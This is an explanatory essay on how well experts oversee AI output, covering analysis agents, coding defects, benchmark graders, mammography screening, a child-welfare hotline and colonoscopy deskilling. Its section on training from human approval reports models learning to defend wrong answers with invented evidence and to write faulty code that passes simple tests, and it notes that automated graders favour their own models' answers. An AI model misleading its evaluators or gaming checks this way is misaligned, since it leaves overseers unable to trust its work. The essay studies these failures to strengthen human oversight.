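It can be sensible for an individual analyst to defer to the agent on such a choice, because agonising over two equally good methods takes time she could use to look for real mistakes. Analysts weren't neutral before agents existed, either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that analysts' prior beliefs can influence which analyses they explore and which result they report. It cites a study in which researchers who favoured immigration and researchers who opposed it analysed the same survey data. An agent with a random leaning could offset an analyst's bias.

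But equally good methods can answer different questions. Weighting every farm equally estimates the service's effect on a typical farm, while weighting by production estimates its effect on the total harvest. Which one matters depends on the cooperative's purpose. An analyst who notices the choice can ask the board or report both results. If she adopts the agent's option without noticing, the board gets one number and doesn't learn that it had a decision to make. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a comment on the trial, data scientist Turner (2026) says he wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives before he puts his name on an analysis.

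The larger problem arises when many analysts use the same agent. Researchers trust a finding more when several independent teams reach it, partly because the teams' idiosyncratic choices tend to cancel out. If the agent leads all the teams toward the same choices, those choices no longer cancel out.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much independence would be lost. Assume that analysts working alone split evenly on a choice, that those with the agent follow it 86% of the time, and that the agent could as easily have leaned the other way. The correlation between any two analysts' choices then rises from zero to

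ρ = (2 × 0.86 − 1)² ≈ 0.52.

Averaging n correlated judgements is worth only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.9. A thousand analysts with the same agent would therefore add about as much independent judgement on that choice as two analysts working alone.

Real analysts share habits and textbooks, so they aren't fully independent to begin with. Ordinary agents may also sway people less than these did, because nobody instructs them to argue for one side. But they still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a "false consensus" if many teams use a model with the same default preferences, and that this could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. In a post about its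 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape our collective understanding of society.

Uniform choices make studies easier to compare. If every study measures productivity the same way, readers can compare the results, and scientific fields often agree on standard methods for this reason. But a field can debate and revise a standard it has adopted openly, while few people would know about a default in a commercial agent, which could change with the next version.

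Experts have some influence over which analysis an agent chooses. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that the way a user framed a medical question could sway that choice. In an experiment with the open model GLM-5.2, the researchers also spelled out which effect they wanted to estimate and which variables came too late to include. They conclude that framing may have less influence when users know what the right analysis is and make that clear. An expert who has already decided what to measure can give such instructions, but many of the participants in the Anthropic trial probably had no view when the agent offered its own.

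### Checks that couldn't expose the fault

When an agent's work does have a right answer, its user can test it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how well people do this by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the built-in checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

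One task was to add up a customer's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant had to spot this by reading the code, or enter a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault.

Participants did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded outcome, they went beyond the built-in checks. Yet they fixed only 28 of the defects. The 43 failures happened at different points:

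| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the built-in checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some had asked the agent to check its own code, but this added no independent judgement about where the code might fail.

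Their confidence was almost no help in spotting failures. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Time spent was a better sign. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on tasks where they failed, though some of that difference may be the time it took to repair the code.

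Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing the field mattered more here than having used the tools. Only seven participants were advanced, and all had rated their own skill.

Participants also improved after the researchers showed them their first-round results. The share of defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice may explain part of the gain. They checked about as often as before, but their checks led them to recognise more of the defects.

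A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced those 11 defects, so the difference could easily be smaller in a larger study.

The experiment used short exercises with planted faults, and some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to check harder. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. A professional who knows her company's software might do considerably better, but she would also have far more code to check.

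### Does the design of agents defeat oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame failures like these on the design of agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that developers tell users to review an agent's work but don't give them workable means to do so. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than she can read them. It may ask her to approve so many actions that she stops paying attention to what she approves. She is also more likely to agree with the agent's recommendation if she sees it before forming her own view.

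Passi, who co-wrote both papers, and Singh give an example of how much there is to read. Researchers asked five cooperating agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the systems they observed, developers put most of their effort into pause buttons and approval requests, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

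Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which future users would check even less carefully. This loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk and don't show that it has happened. They also argue that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

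The best reply is that a manager supervises a capable colleague by agreeing on a plan, letting the colleague work and checking what matters at the end, without watching every step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that close oversight can be costly and undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using. Developers have also started to respond to approval fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests, and it added a mode to Claude Code that shows users the whole plan and lets them edit and approve it before work begins.

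A defender could add that agents may leave fewer flaws to catch. If the drop in serious flaws from 55% to 6% is even partly real, an analyst who oversees an agent imperfectly could still produce better work than one who does everything herself. Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will learn to handle agents as they learned to handle search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for users to judge, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise as it works. The second round of the programming experiment gives the objection some support, because people improved once they learned what they had missed, though at work they often wouldn't find out.

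Reviewing the plan works only if the plan contains the choices that matter. A review wouldn't have caught the fruit-fly error, because the agent departed from a sound plan. Even when a plan includes an important choice, the user may adopt the agent's preference and still count as the person who decided. Participants in the Anthropic trial made all four analytical decisions in that sense, but a coin flip largely determined what they chose.

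More reliable agents would leave people fewer errors to catch, but they wouldn't remove this problem. Even an agent that never made a mistake would have to decide whether a large farm should count for more than a small one, unless the analyst or the board had already decided.

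## How reliable are experts as graders of AI output?

A doctor who approves a faulty draft may harm one patient, but if her verdict goes into a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), it affects what many people believe about the tool. Experts write benchmark tasks, supply the correct answers or grade the replies. Developers also rely on expert verdicts in safety tests and train models on them. A hospital or law firm with no test results of its own may choose a tool by its published scores, so graders' errors can mislead it about where the tool is reliable.

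### How grading errors change a score

Let q be the share of a model's answers that are good, a the share of good answers that graders fail, and b the share of bad answers that they pass. The model's score is then

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b = b + q(1 − a − b).

Suppose graders reject a share a of correct answers and accept a share b of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for every model. The measured gap between two models is then the real gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. If a is 10% and b is 20%, a real gap of 10 points shows up as 7, and the better model still scores higher.

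Experts' grades can rank models wrongly if one model's bad answers are more convincing than another's. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and graders pass 90% of the correct answers from both. If they also pass 20% of the first model's bad answers and 40% of the second's, the first scores 62% and the second 70%, although the two are equally accurate. Hiring more graders won't help if the same fluent writing persuades them all.

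### What agreement between graders means

Researchers often can't measure a and b directly, because they have no better authority than the experts themselves, so they measure how often graders agree. Raw agreement can look high just because most answers are good. If two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers at random, without reading them, they will both pass about 81 and both fail about one, so they will agree about 82% of the time.

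Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two graders agree on 90 of 100 replies, and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Graders can also agree and both be wrong. The primary care doctors who edited AI-written messages missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If two graders independently missed errors at that rate, they would agree on 56% of faulty drafts, and in four out of five of those agreements both would have missed the error.

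### Physicians grading health advice

HealthBench is a widely used test of how well language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets. OpenAI validated this grader by comparing its judgments with physicians'.

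Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the physicians' verdicts. In 29,511 cases, at least two physicians had judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. Because 77% of all verdicts were passes, physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. This figure is approximate because some cases had more than two graders.

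Doctors disagree about as much in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and field trials in which the kappa for diagnosing major depression was 0.28. The disagreement over HealthBench therefore doesn't suggest that its physicians were careless.

Most of the disagreement did not come from a few harsh or lenient graders. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, or on how a particular physician reacted to it. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

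When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should acknowledge it. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not resolve most disagreements.

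More specific criteria may help too. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared physicians with two AI systems in simulated consultations. In ten scenarios, two different actors played the patient, so the researchers could check whether the physicians and the two systems ranked in the same order both times. When ranked by total score on criteria written for each case, their consistency was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Several broad ratings were less consistent. However, ten scenarios is a small sample, and a checklist can give consistent results while leaving out something important.

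### Professionals grading professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including legal documents, financial analyses and engineering designs. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The experts who created the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and each comparison took a grader more than an hour.

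Each grader's verdict counts as 1 if she prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂, agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Graders who tossed a coin between the two pieces of work would reach 50%, and graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would reach 56%. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, 70.8% becomes roughly 0.34 to 0.42.

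The differences GDPval measures between models can be much smaller than the disagreement between its graders. For example, instructing GPT-5 to check its work more rigorously raised its win rate by 5 points, while two experts typically differed by 29 points on a single comparison. The 5-point gain can still be meaningful because OpenAI collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine on each of 220 tasks, and random disagreements largely cancel out over that many.

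Averaging many graders' judgments doesn't remove preferences they share. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, and graders judged its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on following instructions and calculating correctly. An employer who cares mostly about the calculations could reasonably rank GPT-5 above Claude Opus 4.1.

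The graders may also have recognised some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

Expert grading also seems to become less consistent as models improve. In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. HealthBench's physicians likewise agreed on clearly good or bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. That pattern is partly circular, because the study used the same votes to measure both quality and agreement.

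Automated graders make grading cheaper, but they don't solve this problem. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. Developers also judge such a grader by how well it matches experts, so they could mistake a bias that the grader shares with experts for accuracy.

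### Errors in the answer key

Experts may approve a question without fully checking its answer, even when only one answer is correct. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Expert reviewers approved the questions, but the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

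Auditors have since reached very different estimates of how many questions are faulty:

| Audit | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, a research organisation | Biology and chemistry | About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research |
| The exam's makers | Sample of 200 from the whole exam | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter was enough |
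| Alibaba's Qwen team | All 2,500 | 27% passed as released, 46% needed repairs and 28% remained undecided |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, and the last from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. The results differ partly because the auditors used different standards. The exam's makers let each question's author answer objections, and sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if its wording and answer were both sound and it had no serious ambiguity, so their result doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong.

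The makers probably concentrated the errors by keeping questions that leading models got wrong, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models were marked wrong on. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models were marked wrong on all of those, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Expert reviewers then had to find them among questions that were hard for everyone.

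Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. In the makers' own results, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 3.7 points apart. If the errors lowered every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but anyone who took the original scores at face value would have underestimated every model. Some of the gain could come from the audit itself, since Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one sign that a question needed attention, although human experts made the final decisions.

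### Training on human approval

Developers also train models on people's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they approve of, including wrong answers that sound convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on reading questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. People approved more of the answers after the models were trained, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for instance with selective or invented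 evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

In the earlier formula, training raised b without raising q. The models are now old and the graders had little time, so the effect may be quite different in size for a professional who spends an hour on each comparison. The extra time would help her find errors that only require a closer look, but it would help less when she lacks the evidence needed to find them. Developers also now rely more on training tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, where persuasion is rewarded less.

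### Teachers reviewing a mark from an AI

Experts may also have to review grades that an AI has already given. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how the source of a grade affects this review. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, and told each one at random that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

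For some teachers the fair mark was 8, which made the recommendation too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

| Recommended mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.94 | 1.82 |

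When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI, by an average of 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's main result is a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics such as age, education and teaching experience. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error means the AI label could have moved teachers anywhere from 0.64 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further from it.

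The label mattered less than the errors that remained in teachers' marks under either label. The recommended mark was only 3 points off and teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers, yet their marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one on average. No group graded the exercise without a recommended mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this error the recommendation caused.

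Teaching experience made no significant difference to the effect of the label. The effect of a harsh AI mark was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand when they saw the system as competent and responsible. But they asked teachers what they thought of the system only after the grading, so teachers may have formed their opinions to fit the marks they had just given.

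Each teacher saw one invented exercise, and no student's future depended on it. In real grading, the correct mark is usually harder to work out. That difficulty could make teachers rely more on the AI's mark or examine the work more carefully.

### Experts who did the grading again

Experts who oversee an AI grader can avoid its influence by grading everything themselves, but then the AI saves them no work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in four workshops, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The twelve participants had grading experience in psychology or computer science, and half were bachelor's or master's students. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers.

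Most participants began by grading each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They had only about 15 seconds per answer to do this, and soon realised they couldn't finish. One complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything." Another knew the job was to oversee the AI, but the layout looked like an ordinary stack of exams and brought back old habits. One participant also said it was hard to focus on overseeing the system with so little information about it.

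Afterwards, the workshop participants proposed checking only unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and borderline cases where an error could make a student fail. They were guessing, because nobody had told them which answers the AI graded reliably. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants caught, so they can't show whether regrading or selective checking worked better.

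Participants' sympathies also affected what they looked for. One who checked the answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for marks that were too low, reasoning that extra points don't hurt a student. If many graders felt this way, their corrections would raise marks on average, even if each correction was right.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Well before AI could write proofs, mathematicians had to deal with proofs too long for experts to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof combined a long written argument with many computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't check every calculation. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the whole proof in a form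 a computer could verify, and finished in 2014.

AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can referee them. A proof can read fluently and still fail because of one false step among thousands. A proof checker such as Lean removes the need for a person to read every step. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or writing style. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from those axioms, unless the program has a bug.

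People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will rightly accept a proof that the statement is false. A reader also has to know the language's conventions. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if 2 and 3 are treated as natural numbers. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person must decide whether they are acceptable.

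Checking a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. The statement may fit on a few lines while the proof runs to thousands, although the definitions behind the statement can be long. The expert can therefore concentrate on the statement, where her judgement is needed.

Mathematicians may still be unable to explain why a theorem is true after the proof assistant Lean has checked its proof. They often value a proof for a method they can use elsewhere or a connection it reveals between two subjects. Somebody has to find those ideas in the formal steps and explain them so that others can learn them, and Lean doesn't check whether anyone has done this.

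Most professions can't build such a checker because they can't fully specify what makes an answer correct. Whether a treatment plan is right depends on facts that may be missing from the patient's record and on how the patient weighs a longer life against side effects. Whether a contract is good depends on what the client wants and how a court might read it years later. HealthBench's criteria are meant to specify what a good medical answer contains, but physicians still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases about whether a reply met them.

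Outside mathematics, computers can check parts of the work, such as citations and dose limits. Programming is the closest to mathematics in this respect, because a checker can prove that code does exactly what a formal specification requires. But in the experiment where an agent's code ignored refunds, a proof would have exposed the fault only if someone had remembered to include refunds in the specification.

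## What happens to expert oversight in daily practice?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the cases and often plant the errors. Studies of tools in daily use show what professionals do when a mistake could hurt someone and more cases are waiting. The tools in these studies also make errors at their natural rate, which is usually far lower than the rate in experiments with planted errors. In ordinary Swedish screening, only about one in 200 women's examinations leads to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist gets few chances to catch software missing a cancer.

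Studying a deployed tool is realistic, but researchers can't choose which cases it gets wrong, and those cases may be harder for people too. Often researchers can't find out which cases it got wrong. If a child-welfare worker closes a call without an investigation, for example, nobody visits the family to see whether that was the right decision.

### A screening programme that found more cancers

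The best-documented success comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,915 women in the public screening programme to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

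*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes AI-supported reading in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that false alarms did not rise significantly.

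Most of the reduction in work comes from leaving out the second reader. If one examination in ten gets the top score, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-supported screening missed more of these cancers. HealthDay (2026) reports the interval cancer rates, and epocrates reports the specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

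| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, only that the rate with AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. That result held even though most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. ecancer reports that women in that group were also less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, but those counts are even smaller.

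Sensitivity here is the share of all the cancers that screening found:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

Sensitivity rose mainly because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have been found at a later screening, when treatment could be harder, and others might never have caused any trouble. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would test that view.

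### Did the radiologists have to understand the software?

MASAI compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show which part of the new one helped. The software may have pointed radiologists to cancers they would have missed, and the score may also have made them look harder at the riskiest examinations. The trial had no software-only group and didn't vary how much radiologists learned about the software's weaknesses. Its results could have occurred whether or not radiologists knew where the software fails.

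The reading rule partly replaced the reliability map that a radiologist would otherwise have needed. The designers decided in advance which scores required two readers, so nobody had to judge how far to trust the software for each examination. A radiologist could follow the rule without knowing why the threshold was 10.

She would also have had trouble noticing when the line needed to move. *Performance across different versions* compared the software version that MASAI used with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, an update would therefore cut the share of these cancers that depend on a single reader from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of those would have had only one reader under either version, and only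 an analysis of many women's records could reveal that.

The British screening readers in the eye-tracking study caught far fewer cancers when the software failed to mark them than they did without AI. MASAI's radiologists may have missed some cancers for the same reason, but if so, the extra cancers they found with the software's help outnumbered the ones they missed because of it.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

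Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that professionals can correct a deployed tool's errors. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each call from 1 to 20, using public records to estimate the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could close such a call only with a supervisor's approval.

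Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for some of the software's inputs. A family with a long history of contact with child welfare could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The fault created a rare natural experiment, since no ethics board would let researchers introduce such errors into the scores for real reports of child abuse.

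The workers often corrected for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% to investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about as often as calls that had it.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls with the label, a modest difference. Below the top of the scale, there was little sign that they recognised exaggerated scores. They were better at catching scores that were too low, which is the safer strength because an underestimated risk could leave a child in danger, while an exaggerated one leads to an unnecessary visit. Overriding a correct score wasn't always a mistake, because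 workers also had to consider what the caller said, any recent investigations and the resources available.

The results of the investigations are some evidence that these were good decisions. For calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and after 15% of the others. But these figures cover only the calls that workers sent to investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues otherwise measured decisions against the recalculated score, which is only a prediction.

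The workers don't seem to have simply ignored the software, although that would also explain why their decisions matched the true scores better than the displayed ones. They investigated 58% of the calls that deserved a mandatory label before the software arrived in August 2016 and 71% afterwards, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. It remains unclear how much of that change the displayed scores caused, because the workers investigated these high-risk calls at a similar rate even when the displayed score was low.

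### What the screeners could see

The workers could correct the scores because they had information that didn't pass through the software. They heard or read the caller's account, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. If the software wrongly counted no earlier reports about a family, a worker could find those reports in the file.

They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to read the records and had time to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later and had always had a score would do as well, but it is impossible to tell from the data.

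The display may have helped by showing workers only a score, without an explanation or a list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. The fault would then have misled them through the list as well as the score.

The hotline workers' errors had a different source from the software's. Radiologists rarely have this advantage to the same degree, because they and their software usually examine the same image, and a poor image may cause both to make mistakes.

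The workers could correct individual calls without understanding what had gone wrong. They compensated for many low scores but don't seem to have recognised that the software was reading zeros where records existed. Someone had to compare the software's inputs with the records across many calls to find the fault.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The hotline workers had practised without the software, but professionals who use a tool every day may get less of that practice. For example, doctors who perform colonoscopies can now use software that highlights suspected growths on the video from inside the bowel. These doctors look especially for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

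In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the doctors did some examinations with the software and some without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

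The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies.

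Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, was surprised by the result. He suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2025). But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using the software, so other changes at the centres could have contributed.

The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived to 1,382 in the three months after, counting those with and without AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as why they needed an examination.

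Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the rate without AI in the same period but below the 28.4% from before the centres introduced the software. AI usually raises detection in trials, so this result suggests that something else lowered it at these centres. The result is also consistent with the doctors having become less thorough and the software making up for only half of the loss.

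Even if the software caused the effect, doctors may have become less careful rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. She might still recognise one but search less carefully, because she has got used to waiting for the software to highlight it. She could correct that habit much faster than she could relearn a lost skill.

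Later evidence has been more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets their results as a sign that doctors who use detection software keep learning. But good results with the software on would not rule out worse performance with it off. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform unaided. The Polish study justifies running such a test, but it doesn't establish that routine use of AI makes doctors worse.

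### Why lost skill would weaken oversight

A loss of skill would matter most when the software fails, and patients might not be able to tell that anything had changed until then. Suppose the software marks 80% of adenomas and a doctor would notice 70% on her own. If their misses are independent, together they miss

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

If the share she notices alone falls by a fifth, to 56%, they miss

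0.2 × 0.44 = 8.8%.

Together, she and the software still catch more than 91% of adenomas, so her results look good, but they miss almost 50% more than before. When the software is switched off for a day, she misses 44% of adenomas instead of 30%. If an update stops the software from recognising a certain kind of adenoma, her miss rate for that kind rises in the same way, but nobody warns her to look harder.

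A less skilled reviewer corrects fewer of the tool's errors, so fewer mistaken changes to its correct outputs are enough to make her review do more harm than good. A hospital can check whether the software has got worse by having doctors read some cases without it and comparing the results, but only if those doctors are still good at the task.

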